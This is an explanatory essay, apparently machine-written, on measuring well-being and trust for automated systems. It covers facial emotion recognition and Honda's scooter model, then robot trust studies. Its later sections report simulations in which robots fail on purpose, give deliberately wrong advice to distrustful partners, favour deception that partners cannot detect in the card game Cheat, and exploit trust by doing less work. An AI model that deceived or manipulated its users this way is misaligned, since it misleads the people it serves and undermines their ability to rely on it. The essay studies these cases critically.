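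Almost everyone is sad or worried at times, so mental health screening questionnaires ask about longer periods to detect whether such feelings persist. For the WHO-5, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how often each of five statements was true of them over the past two weeks. The researcher multiplies the sum of the ratings by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 indicates a low level of positive feeling. A daily WHO-5 would be nearly useless for tracking well-being from day to day, because consecutive answers would share 13 of their 14 days.

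### Reading feelings from faces

The OECD also rules out proxy answers, in which one member of a household reports on another's subjective well-being, even when the two are married. This rule applies to official surveys, where interviewers can usually ask the person directly, and it does not prove that observers know nothing about someone's well-being. But a camera in a car captures much less about a person than a spouse knows.

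Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements reveal emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. In their account, a useful sign of anger must be reliable, meaning that angry people usually show it, and specific, meaning that people who are not angry usually do not. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not consistently enough across people, situations and cultures to diagnose any emotional state from a face.

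In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They may also cry, smile or widen their eyes. *Darwin Was Wrong*, an article on Jerz's Literacy Weblog, puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures.

The formula used earlier for the scooter's override button shows how little a scowl would reveal. Suppose that a driver is angry 5% of the time and scowls 25% of the time when angry. Suppose she also scowls 5% of the time when she is not angry, because of low sun or a difficult junction. Then:

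P(angry, given a scowl) = (0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

About four out of five scowls would occur when she is not angry. If she scowled 35% of the time when angry instead of 25%, the probability that a scowl indicates anger would rise only to 0.27. If she instead scowled 1% of the time when not angry, rather than 5%, it would rise to 0.57. Specificity matters more here because she is usually not angry. The absence of a scowl is even less informative, since it lowers the probability of anger only from 5% to 4%.

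Some evidence gives more support to inferring emotions from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished different emotional experiences. The two results are compatible because a pattern can be clear across tens of thousands of videos but too weak to show what one driver feels at one junction.

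Much of the older research used posed faces. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused how accurately people read someone's inner emotion with how they respond to an outward appearance. A photograph of a model pretending to be afraid can help researchers study only the response to appearance, because the model may not feel afraid. Deliberate displays also vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only three of these, fear, happiness and surprise, with moderate reliability and specificity.

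### How accurate the software is

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models that can process images. Four of them, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the expression correctly on more than 60% of the faces. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25%, mostly because they could not extract enough information from blurry pictures. Some models exceeded 70% on the easier photo collections, but the best reached only about 50% on the harder ones.

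Overall accuracy hides large differences between emotions. Most of the models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time, but nearly all of them failed on contempt, where the best result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20.49%. A system with this profile would detect a user's pleasure much more reliably than the user's contempt for it.

Every model tested on video in *MME-Emotion* (2025) scored below 40% on recognising emotions, even though video provides more information than a photograph. Models that processed sound as well as images and text often did worse than those without sound. *MME-Emotion* suggests that the words, face and voice may give redundant or conflicting clues, and that current models combine them badly. *Darwin Was Wrong* extends the objection about faces to voices, brain activity and other bodily signals, which all vary greatly within any one emotion.

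These figures may understate what a purpose-built product could do. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, found that general models performed worse than specialised video systems without further training, and that training them on emotional material narrowed the gap. The models tested were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

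Higher scores would not prove that models recognise what people feel, because most tests count an answer as correct if it matches the label an observer chose. The observer did not feel the emotion and may be wrong, and observers also disagree. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found that many lines of dialogue in the standard collections have no clearly agreed label, so it counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any emotion that human annotators had chosen.

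They also measured how often the models agreed with each other. On four collections of conversations, agreement ranged from 59% to 69%, and much of it was on neutral and positive emotions. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Two of the four collections, MELD and EmoryNLP, consist of dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*, so the annotators were labelling the feelings of fictional characters, and their labels cannot be checked against the speakers' own accounts.

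*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) uses a better standard, the writers' own descriptions of their emotions, which are closer to what they felt than a stranger's label is. It tests models on 33,679 Reddit posts in which writers disclosed their emotions, using 251 different labels. In ISEAR, an older collection of self-reports, people described events for only seven emotions chosen in advance. However, people who describe their feelings on Reddit may not resemble those who keep them private.

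Even perfect emotion recognition would cover only one of the OECD's three parts of subjective well-being. Software could detect the smoker's enjoyment and the athlete's discomfort and still misjudge which of them has greater well-being.

### When minutes and years disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can assess well-being at a moment or over a whole life, and that some philosophers consider only whole-life assessment appropriate. Software designers need measurements sooner than that, so they have to choose how often to measure well-being.

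Readings at different intervals can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a man talks to a chatbot twice a day, and that each conversation raises his mood by 1 point out of 10 for an hour. Suppose also that each one slightly reduces his contact with friends, which permanently lowers his usual mood by 0.002 points. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any small, lasting cost:

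- Two improved hours out of 16 waking hours raise his average mood by 2/16, or 0.125 points.
- His usual mood falls by 0.004 points a day, so after about 31 days the loss cancels the gain.
- After a year, his usual mood is 1.46 points lower than when he started.

Software that compared his mood just before and just after each conversation would record an improvement after all 730 conversations. Asking him once a year about his life would probably show a decline. These results conflict even under hedonism, because from the second month onwards he has less pleasure on an average day than he had before the chatbot.

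The opposite is also common. An athlete in training, or a parent with a newborn baby, may feel worse from moment to moment than before and still report a better year. Software that reacted to every sign of tiredness or strain might advise the athlete to stop training.

Gains can also fade without causing any harm. Anderson and colleagues point out that people get used to many improvements. *Subjective Wellbeing*, on the blog Replication Index, attributes this partly to aspirations rising along with income, housing and possessions. It adds that changes in health, relationships or status can have lasting effects, so people do not always return to the same level of happiness. If a new feature makes users happier for a week, that week's readings therefore cannot show whether it has lasting value.

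Averaging the readings does not solve the problem, because an average does not reflect their order. Three years rated 3, 5 and 7 have the same average as years rated 7, 5 and 3, but some philosophers hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if total well-being is the same.

Yearly questions also have weaknesses. Answers can depend on the preceding question, so the OECD advises against asking about life satisfaction right after asking about income or discrimination. Many things happen in a year, so a lower score may be due to a divorce rather than the chatbot. Measuring well-being every waking minute would also produce about 350,000 readings a year, so if every reading had the same weight as the yearly answer, the yearly answer would have almost no effect on the result.

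Slow measures of well-being are better suited to checking fast ones. A designer could track pleasantness during use and ask a sample of users about their lives every six months. Comparing these users with similar people who did not have the product would help separate its effects from those of events such as divorces and new jobs. If pleasantness during use kept rising while users' answers about their lives worsened relative to the comparison group's, the designer would know that pleasantness was the wrong proxy.

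## A model that tracks trust and well-being together

Zahedi and colleagues modelled the rider of a scooter that has seconds to decide whether to let a delivery robot pass. A yearly rating of her life as a whole would be too infrequent to guide such decisions, so they defined well-being narrowly enough for her to rate it after every encounter.

All four researchers worked for the vehicle maker Honda. In its description of a workshop it held in 2024, the Honda Research Institute argues that safety alone may not persuade people to accept automated scooters and delivery robots. It uses a Japanese distinction between *anzen*, physical safety, and *anshin*, feeling at ease. It also cites Paris, where about nine in ten voters backed a ban on electric scooters in 2023. The vote shows that scooters can annoy residents, but because those scooters had human riders, it doesn't show that more considerate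 behaviour by automated ones would help.

### The hidden quantities and the two networks

The model keeps a belief about four hidden quantities:

- the rider's well-being, from 0 to 1
- the rider's trust in the scooter, from 0 to 1
- the rider's intention, meaning whether she wants the scooter to yield
- the other road user's well-being, from 0 to 1

The model links trust and well-being to whether the scooter yielded, whether the other road user yielded, and whether the scooter did what the rider wanted. Zahedi and colleagues call this last factor "alignment".

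Sometimes the scooter decides who gives way and sometimes the robot does, so there are two dynamic Bayesian networks, one for each case. Keeping them separate lets the software handle encounters in any order, such as three robots in a row that all give way. For the rider, the two networks contain these probabilities:

scooter decides: P(state now | state before, scooter's action, alignment)

robot decides: P(state now | state before, robot's action)

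"State" here covers the rider's well-being, trust and intention. The robot's well-being depends on its previous value and on the action of whichever party decided.

To store these probabilities in tables, the researchers divided the well-being and trust scales into six bins each. Suppose a rider's answers to the well-being questions average 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. That converts to (4.9 − 1) / 6 = 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which falls in the fourth bin if the bins are equally wide. Each bin then covers one point on the questionnaire, so a rider who improved from 4.1 to 4.9 would stay in the same bin.

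The probabilities come from counting. For each combination of earlier state and action, the researchers counted how many observations ended in each bin and added a constant α to every count:

P(bin) = (count in the bin + α) / (total count + 6α)

If α is 1 and four of ten observations ended in the fifth bin, that bin's probability is 5/16, or 0.31. A bin with no observations gets 1/16, or 0.06. Adding α stops the model from treating an outcome as impossible because nobody in the study showed it. But in rows with very little data, α largely determines the result.

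The belief then changes by the same forecast and correction as in the simpler scooter example. The evidence is now the scooter's action, the robot's action and alignment, instead of the rider pressing an override button. Only alignment gives any information about the individual rider, and the software can work it out only if it already has her intention. Without that information, the software will produce identical estimates for two riders with the same starting estimate and the same encounters, even if one is relaxed and the other is gripping the handlebar.

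Mehrotra, Zahedi and colleagues (2023) appear to have analysed the same study in *Wellbeing in Future Mobility*. (Shashank Mehrotra of Honda is not the Mehrotra who led the review of appropriate trust.) They left intention and alignment out of their predictive model because these "cannot be obtained in real applications", and used braking instead. Participants could press the space bar whenever they thought the scooter should slow down, and those who pressed it more often during the first encounter of a ride reported lower well-being. The 2025 model has no variable for braking, although braking is the closest thing in the study to an override button.

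### Three hundred people watch a scooter

The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each $3 for about 25 minutes. Participants watched simulator videos filmed from the rider's viewpoint. Human operators had steered the scooter so that no particular driving software would affect the results. Pressing the space bar did not slow the scooter, and Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of control can affect both well-being and trust.

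Each participant watched two rides with two encounters each. In the first encounter of a ride, the robot either yielded or did not. In the second, the scooter had to decide, and participants said what they wanted it to do before they saw what it did. Its action followed the experimental plan whatever they answered. After every encounter they rated eight items on a seven-point scale:

| Item | Counts towards |
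|---|---|
| Content with the relation with the robot | Well-being |
| The robot handles others in a positive manner | Well-being |
| Worried or confident during the trip | Well-being |
| Tired or alert during the trip | Well-being |
| The trip worked poorly or well | Well-being |
| The trip contributes to my well-being | Well-being |
| Trust in the robots nearby | Well-being |
| Trust in the self-driving scooter | Trust |

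The well-being score is the average of the first seven items, so the only item that measures well-being directly has a weight of one seventh, the same as trust in nearby robots. If a rider's trust in robots rose from 3 to 6 and nothing else changed, her well-being score would rise by 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43.

Zahedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between well-being and trust, so the two share about half of their variation. Some of this overlap comes from the questionnaire, because the two trust items have almost the same wording and people who tend to agree with any friendly statement would score high on both measures. Recalculating the correlation without the item on trust in robots would remove part of the problem.

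Participants reported higher well-being when the robot yielded to them, and more trust in the scooter when it yielded to the robot. Well-being and trust were both higher when the scooter did what the participant wanted. These effects are moderate, as the published test statistics imply that the robot's yielding accounts for about 9% of the variation in well-being and the scooter's yielding about 5% of the variation in trust.

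The effect of alignment is hard to interpret because participants had just said what they wanted, and being asked for a preference and then overruled is irritating in itself. Riders might be less annoyed by a scooter that did the opposite of what they wanted if it had never asked them.

The 2023 analysis is also less encouraging about alignment. It used only the item that asks directly about well-being, and allowed for the likelihood that a participant would give similar answers for both rides. When the scooter decided, the only statistically significant predictor of well-being it reports is whether participants had said beforehand that dealings with other road users generally contribute to their well-being. It reports no significant effect of the scooter's action or of alignment. The scooter's yielding did raise trust in the scooter, by 0.74 points. The study therefore provides better evidence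 that considerate driving builds trust than that it improves riders' well-being.

### The accuracy figures and their missing baseline

Zahedi and colleagues tested their model 100 times, each time fitting it to four fifths of the data and using it to predict the rest. Its predictions were correct 77% of the time for well-being, 67% for trust and 95% for intention.

Neither the paper nor its appendices compare these figures with a baseline. A better baseline than random guessing, which would be right only 17% of the time with six bins, would be to predict that each rider stays in the same bin as before. That prediction could often be right, because a bin covers a full point and most of the measured effects are smaller. In the 2023 analysis, for example, the robot's yielding raised the direct well-being rating by only 0.29 points. The data and code are on GitHub, so anyone could calculate how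 often riders changed bins.

Well-being may also have been easier to predict than trust because its score was an average of seven answers. Such an average usually varies less than a single answer, so more of the well-being scores probably fell into the same few bins.

The 95% for intention may be less impressive than it looks. If the scooter yielded and this matched the rider's intention, she wanted it to yield, so anyone who knows those two facts can deduce her intention without a model. The paper lists both facts as evidence but does not specify whether the model was given them in this test.

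Mehrotra and colleagues also tested their model on a task closer to what a tracking system must do, which is detect change. The model predicted whether a participant's well-being would fall between the first and second encounters of a ride, and was right 69% of the time. However, they counted an unchanged score as an increase, so always guessing "increase" would probably have been right more than half the time. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, the model was given pairs of rides in which well-being fell in only one. It assigned the higher chance of an increase to the correct ride in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

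### Turning the estimates into decisions

Zahedi and colleagues extended their networks into what researchers usually call an influence diagram, so that the machine could choose an action. This is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for something the machine can choose, here whether to yield, and a utility node holds the number the machine should maximise. Arrows into the decision node show what information the machine has when it chooses. For each action, the software multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

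An influence diagram also shows the value of a piece of information. Suppose three out of four riders want the scooter to yield, and a rider's well-being is 0.70 if the scooter does what she wants and 0.60 if it does not (these numbers are invented). Always yielding gives an average of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.675. Always driving on gives 0.625, so a scooter with no information about its rider should yield. If it could ask each rider first, the average would be 0.70. The value of her answer is 0.70 − 0.675 = 0.025.

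Zahedi and colleagues worked out the best action for three objectives:

| Objective | No evidence | Previous well-being available | Intention available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider's well-being | Yield | Yield, unless well-being was 0.18 or lower | Do what the rider wants |
| The rider's trust | Yield | Yield | Do what the rider wants |
| The rider's and the robot's well-being, less the cost of yielding | Yield if the cost is below about 0.2 | Between about 0.2 and 0.4, mostly drive on unless well-being is very high | Yield if the cost is below about 0.2 |

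If the scooter knows the rider's intention, it can maximise both her well-being and her trust by doing what she asks. A scooter with two buttons, "let it pass" and "go first", could follow the same policy without estimating anything. The model is useful only when nobody has asked the rider or she has no time to answer.

The exception for very unhappy riders is less certain than the rest of the table. A score of 0.18 corresponds to an average answer of about 2 out of 7, and few people are likely to have rated a short video that low, so the rule may depend on a handful of answers and the added constant. Mehrotra and colleagues' model produced a similar pattern, and they suggest this is because people with low well-being put their own needs first. The similarity is weak support for the exception, since both models appear to use the same answers.

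The 2023 policy also depended on the previous encounter. If the last robot had refused to give way, the policy recommended driving on even for riders with fairly high well-being. If the last robot had yielded, the policy recommended yielding to the next one unless the rider's well-being was too low. Mehrotra and colleagues see this as a known habit of passing help on to someone other than the helper. The 2025 policies contain no such rule, so the choice of model affects what the scooter does even when the underlying study is the same.

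Knowing the rider's previous trust does not change the scooter's best action, whether the goal is well-being, trust or the trade-off with cost, where the threshold stays at about 0.2. By the calculation above, this information therefore has no value, yet Zahedi and colleagues list previous trust among the variables with a positive value of information. Their list may reflect only the arrows in the diagram, which show what could be useful before anyone fills in the probabilities.

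This follows from how the researchers set up the problem. In Akash and colleagues' building search, trust mattered because players with high trust followed the robot's advice even when it was bad. In the Honda model, the rider can't override the scooter or do anything else, so distrust carries no penalty for the scooter. Adding riders' brake presses and a penalty for sudden stops would give the model a behavior to predict from its trust estimate.

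### Rider, bystander and operating cost

When the scooter yields, it has to stop or change direction, which takes time and energy. The third objective weighs this cost against the well-being of the rider and of the other road user. As printed, the formula for yielding is:

U = w + wᴼ + C

Here w is the rider's well-being, wᴼ is the other road user's, and C is a cost of zero or more. Adding C must be a slip, because it would make yielding more attractive as the cost rises. In the published policies, the scooter stops yielding as the cost rises, which makes sense only if C is subtracted.

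The invented riders from the previous example show how the trade-off works. Suppose also that the other road user's well-being is 0.65 if the scooter yields and 0.50 if it drives on.

| What the software has been told | Yield, before subtracting the cost | Drive on | Yield if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this rider | 0.675 + 0.65 = 1.325 | 0.625 + 0.50 = 1.125 | 0.20 |
| The rider wants to yield | 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.25 |
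| The rider wants to drive on | 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25 | 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20 | 0.05 |

With a penalty of 0.15 for yielding, the scooter yields if it has no information about the rider, because yielding is worth 1.325 − 0.15 = 1.175 and driving on is worth 1.125. If she has said that she wants to drive on, it does.

The rider's answer moves the threshold by 0.20, twice the 0.10 that she gains by getting her way. The same relation holds for any numbers, as long as both kinds of rider gain equally. However, Zahedi and colleagues report a threshold of about 0.2 whether or not the rider's intention is available. Taken literally, this would mean that riders gain almost nothing by getting their way and nearly all the benefit of yielding goes to the robot. That is hard to reconcile with their data, in which alignment had about as strong an effect as the robot's yielding. The reported 0.2 may be a rounded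 summary of thresholds that differ.

A designer would also have to decide what a cost of 0.2 means. It equals 1.2 points on the seven-point questionnaire, but the paper does not convert it into seconds or units of energy. If each second of delay adds 0.05 to the cost, the scooter in the example will stop for 3 seconds but not for 5. If each second adds 0.10, it won't stop even for 3. Most of the ethical judgement lies in choosing this conversion rate, and data about riders cannot settle that choice.

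Counting the rider and the other road user equally is another judgement. If the other person counted twice as much, perhaps because she never agreed to share the pavement with scooters, the threshold when nothing is known about the rider would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. The formula also includes only one other road user, so it cannot be used to decide whether to stop for a group of five.

At costs between 0.2 and 0.4, the scooter mostly drives on unless the rider or the other road user already has very high well-being. The software picks the action with the larger total, regardless of who needs the benefit more. A pedestrian having a terrible day could therefore be less likely to get the right of way than a cheerful one. Many people would want the opposite, and a designer could get closer to that by giving more weight to gains for people with low well-being.

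### The robot's assumed well-being

Zahedi and colleagues did not measure the well-being of the other road user, a delivery robot. They assumed that the scooter's actions affect the robot in the same way as the robot's actions affect the rider. The published curves for the other road user, which rise when the scooter yields and fall when it does not, therefore show the riders' answers with the roles reversed.

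The assumption is easier to defend if the robot stands in for a person, since people on pavements probably like others to give way. But a rider sits on a moving machine, has chosen to use it and may be in a hurry. A pedestrian with a pram may care mainly about not being hit, and would then benefit more when the scooter yields than a rider does when a slow delivery robot stops for her. Someone who needs time to work out what the scooter is doing might prefer it to keep going.

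Researchers can measure this directly by putting participants in the other road user's place. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) reports an in-person study in which 30 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car while an automated vehicle merged nearby. They rated their comfort, trust in the automated vehicle and ability to anticipate it under three versions of its controller. A similar study of pedestrians and scooter riders could replace the assumption of symmetry with ratings from the people affected.

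### Ten encounters from data on four

Zahedi and colleagues also ran their model through ten consecutive encounters. The rider's estimated well-being rose when the scooter always did what she wanted and fell when it never did. But each participant had seen only four encounters, and the scooter had made the decision in two of them. The rest of each curve comes from applying the same table of probabilities repeatedly.

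This procedure limits the shapes the curves can have. Because the added constant gives every bin some probability, repeating the same conditions always brings the estimate towards a stable level, wherever it started. The model also assumes that a tenth refusal affects a rider just as a first would if she were in the same state. A real rider might have stopped caring by the tenth, or stopped using the scooter.

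The model can forecast ten encounters, but the policies plan for only one at a time, which can make the scooter yield too rarely. In the invented trade-off, yielding is worth 0.05 to the average rider and 0.15 to the other road user. Suppose half of any gain in the rider's well-being lasts until the next encounter, half of that until the one after, and so on. Over a long trip, the rider's gain is then worth 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.10. If the scooter meets someone new each time, the other road user's gain counts only once, and the threshold penalty, below which the scooter should yield, rises from 0.20 to 0.25. At a penalty of 0.22, a scooter that plans for one encounter would drive on, while one that plans for the whole trip would yield.

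Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that four encounters may not show how trust and well-being develop in the long term, and they plan to collect data over a longer period. They also want to include more road users and other kinds of vehicle, since they studied only a scooter and a robot in places with no formal rules about who gives way.

With longer studies, researchers could also fit the model to individuals. The Honda model uses one set of probabilities for everyone, even though in the 2023 analysis participants' general attitude to other road users predicted their well-being better than anything the scooter or robot did. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a separate model to each driver and estimate that about eight minutes of driving can be enough to fit one.

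The policies still need to be tested with riders. In 2023, Mehrotra and colleagues wrote that future work would evaluate their policies in user studies, but the 2025 paper evaluates its policies only by calculation within the model. The Honda group does not appear to have published a live test since then. A useful test would compare riders' ratings of a scooter that follows the model, one that always yields, and one with two buttons. The model's results suggest that it would be difficult to get higher ratings than the scooter with buttons.

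## What happens when a system tries to raise trust

One of the policies that Zahedi and colleagues worked out for their scooter maximises the rider's trust. The argument for this goal is that people use machines they trust and benefit from using them. Designers worry about too little trust because people may reject machines they don't trust, as the paper mill operators rejected their automated controllers.

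Raising trust increases use only if distrust was holding people back, and more use is a benefit only where the system does better than the person would alone. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) adopts Lee and See's point that raising trust is appropriate only when the system is trustworthy, and concludes that a robot's explanations should align trust with what the robot can do. Rezaei Khavas (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise holds that designers should calibrate trust instead of maximising it.

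### A reassuring display

Suppose that an assistant's advice is right 70% of the time and that its user expects it to be right 60% of the time. The designer could add a green tick beside every piece of advice. The tick carries no information, because it appears whether the advice is right or wrong, but it lifts the user's trust to 0.85. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Trust | Reliability | Gap |
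|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tick | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| With the tick | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Showing the tick raises trust from 0.60 to 0.85, but widens the gap between trust and reliability from 0.10 to 0.15. A system that maximises trust therefore shows the tick, while one that minimises the gap does not.

Whether the tick harms the user depends on what she does with the extra trust. In the building search, where light armour was the better choice only for players more than 80% sure that the building was empty, the tick would persuade a player to take advice that she had been right to refuse. But if mistakes did less harm, so that light armour was the better choice for anyone more than 65% sure, the robot's 70% would justify following it. The player whose trust is 0.60 would then be wrong to refuse, and the tick would help her even though it makes her trust less accurate.

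The size of the gap is therefore only a rough guide to harm, and it does not show whether the user trusts the system too much or too little. A system that minimises the gap would accept a display that raised trust to 0.78, because the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.08, although the user would then expect too much instead of too little. A designer who thinks overtrust is twice as bad as undertrust could double the gap whenever trust exceeds reliability. The display would then score 0.16, and the system would reject it.

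### Trust as a means to better teamwork

The table-clearing robot described earlier changed people's trust only as a means to a better team score. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass for it to clear with a person. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or takes over. The team scores these points:

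| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the glass to the robot is better than intervening, on average, only if the robot's chance of success is above 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%. Leaving a bottle to the robot carries no risk, so even a distrustful person has no reason to intervene.

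The longer version of the study, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, fitted the model to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and the drop after a failure was larger when trust was high. A model that included trust predicted people's interventions only slightly better than one that left it out, and it had more parameters, so this is weak evidence for including trust.

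The researchers then compared two robots, with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. One robot ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The other planned with the trust model and started with the bottles. Neither robot ever failed, but the participants did not know this in advance. Online, people who worked with the trust-planning robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, they never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. Teams with this robot scored higher in both settings.

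Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust-planning robot did better because it reached for the glass after it had earned some trust. The experiments did not include a robot that moved the safest objects first. Such a robot would have followed much the same order without estimating anyone's trust.

For a robot that sometimes fails, the evidence comes from simulation. The researchers assumed the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten, so the team would lose 7.8 points on average if it left the glass to the robot. They also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. They computed one policy that maximised the team's score and another that maximised trust.

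The score-maximising robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person lets it continue, the robot takes this as a sign of high trust and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will probably step in when it reaches for the glass. If the person takes over the can, the robot has no need to lower trust and does not fail on purpose. The trust-maximising robot starts with the glass, because the person trusts it least at the beginning and is most likely to intervene. If the person does intervene, they will not see the robot fail.

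Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the score-maximising robot averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising robot −1.65. Maximising trust therefore lowered the team's score, but only slightly. The published test statistic implies that the choice of policy accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and the difference is statistically significant only because there were so many runs.

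Both robots also did worse than no robot, since a person who cleared the whole table alone would score 0. If the robot could warn the person about the glass, and the person believed it and left everything else to the robot, the team would score 3 × 0.3 + 2 = 2.9. The robot arm could not speak, so the policy used dropped bottles as the warning.

That warning gives the person a false belief about bottles so that they will make the right decision about the glass. This works in the model because it uses a single number for trust in everything the robot does. Real people might conclude that the robot is bad with bottles and still let it lift the glass.

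### Advice that is wrong on purpose

A robot that gives advice can mislead people more directly. In a 2021 simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot advises a person who searches 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends for or against wearing protective gear. The person's trust follows the Beta model described earlier, with a failure counting twice as much as a success, and the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust.

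The robot's behaviour depends on how it models people who do not follow its advice. Under the "disuse" model, they ignore the advice and use their own judgement. Under the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose that the robot is sure there is a threat and that trust is 0.30. With the costs in the simulation, which combine injury and time, searching the site costs 61 with gear and 110 without. Under the reverse psychology model, the expected costs are:

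- recommend gear: 0.30 × 61 + 0.70 × 110 = 95.3
- recommend no gear: 0.70 × 61 + 0.30 × 110 = 75.7

Giving a distrustful person bad advice saves about 20 points here because the person will probably do the opposite. The bad advice also lowers trust when the threat turns up, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite again at the next site. A robot rewarded only for the mission therefore recommended the opposite of what it wanted distrustful partners to do. When trust was near 0.50, the robot tended to lower it rather than raise it, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

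The robot stopped deceiving people when it assumed they followed the disuse model. Misleading them gains the robot nothing, because people who ignore its advice act the same way regardless, and those who follow it do better when the advice is good. High trust was valuable only because the robot had better information than the person. When Guo and colleagues gave the person the better information in the model, the robot did better with a partner who distrusted it.

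Guo and colleagues cite research that found people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether people do the opposite of what a robot advises. A wrong assumption either way leads to worse results. The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for an accurate robot whose partner starts with a trust level of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

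| What the robot assumes a distrustful partner does | What the partner really does | Score, mission reward only | Score, with a bonus for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| The opposite | Uses own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Uses own judgement | The opposite | −878 | −877 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | −711 | −713 |

The best result came when the robot correctly assumed that its partner would use their own judgement, so it had no reason to mislead them. When it instead assumed that the same partner would do the opposite of what it recommended, the team lost 98 points.

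### Rewarding trust as a remedy

The last column of the table shows the remedy Guo and colleagues propose, a bonus for gaining trust that falls from about 30 points at the first site to less than 0.1 at the fifteenth. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations when several sites remained, even if trust was slightly below 0.50. At the last site it still misled a distrustful partner, because the bonus had almost vanished and there was no later site where trust could be useful.

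The bonus barely lowered the average score when trust started at 0.67. When trust started at 0.33 and the partner actually did the opposite, the bonus lowered the average score from −768 to −833, but trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22.

This remedy for trust manipulation itself rewards the robot for gaining trust. It worked because trust in the simulation can rise only when the robot's recommendation turns out to be right, and Guo and colleagues gave the bonus under exactly that condition, so in effect they rewarded accurate advice. In a real product, showing the green tick would earn a bonus for trust without making the advice more accurate.

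*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a setting where people do not always find out that advice was wrong. In the card game Cheat, a player lays cards face down and announces what they are, and an opponent can challenge the claim. A robot knows whether the opposing player is cheating and advises its human partner whether to challenge. The players turn the cards over only after a challenge, so the partner's trust changes only then.

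A robot rewarded only for the team's result used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner, as the robot in the search mission did. Yu and colleagues compared it with two robots that were also rewarded for trust, one all the time and the other only when its estimate of trust was below 0.50. This threshold rule follows the paper's formula, although one passage describes the opposite rule. The table shows how often each robot misled a distrustful partner.

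| Reward | When the opponent was cheating | When the opponent was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Team result only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team result and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, and trust only when it is low | 192 | 1,468 |

If the opponent is cheating and the robot advises against a challenge, a partner who challenges anyway sees from the cards that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest and the robot advises a challenge, a partner who declines doesn't see the cards, so the bad advice goes undetected. The third robot therefore reduced detectable deception by 94%, but used the undetectable kind more than three times as often as the first robot.

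Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and team performance. It is also a warning, because the reward for trust penalised deception only when the partner could discover it. When trust was low, the third robot's partner made the right decision only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for the first robot's partner and 53% for the partner of a robot that gave random advice. All the players were simulated, so a real partner might have become suspicious much earlier, for example if they noticed that the robot kept recommending challenges against honest players.

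### Using trust without raising it

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a different kind of trust, the assumption that a robot acts only to get its task done and not to influence whoever is watching. In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates at the same time. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end. In each round, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of theirs.

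If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries all four plates. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4, and the person scores 4. If the person does not know the costs, the robot can carry one plate and stop. A trusting person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and brings two more. Only three plates reach the table, but the robot's score rises to 2.8 while the person's falls to 2.

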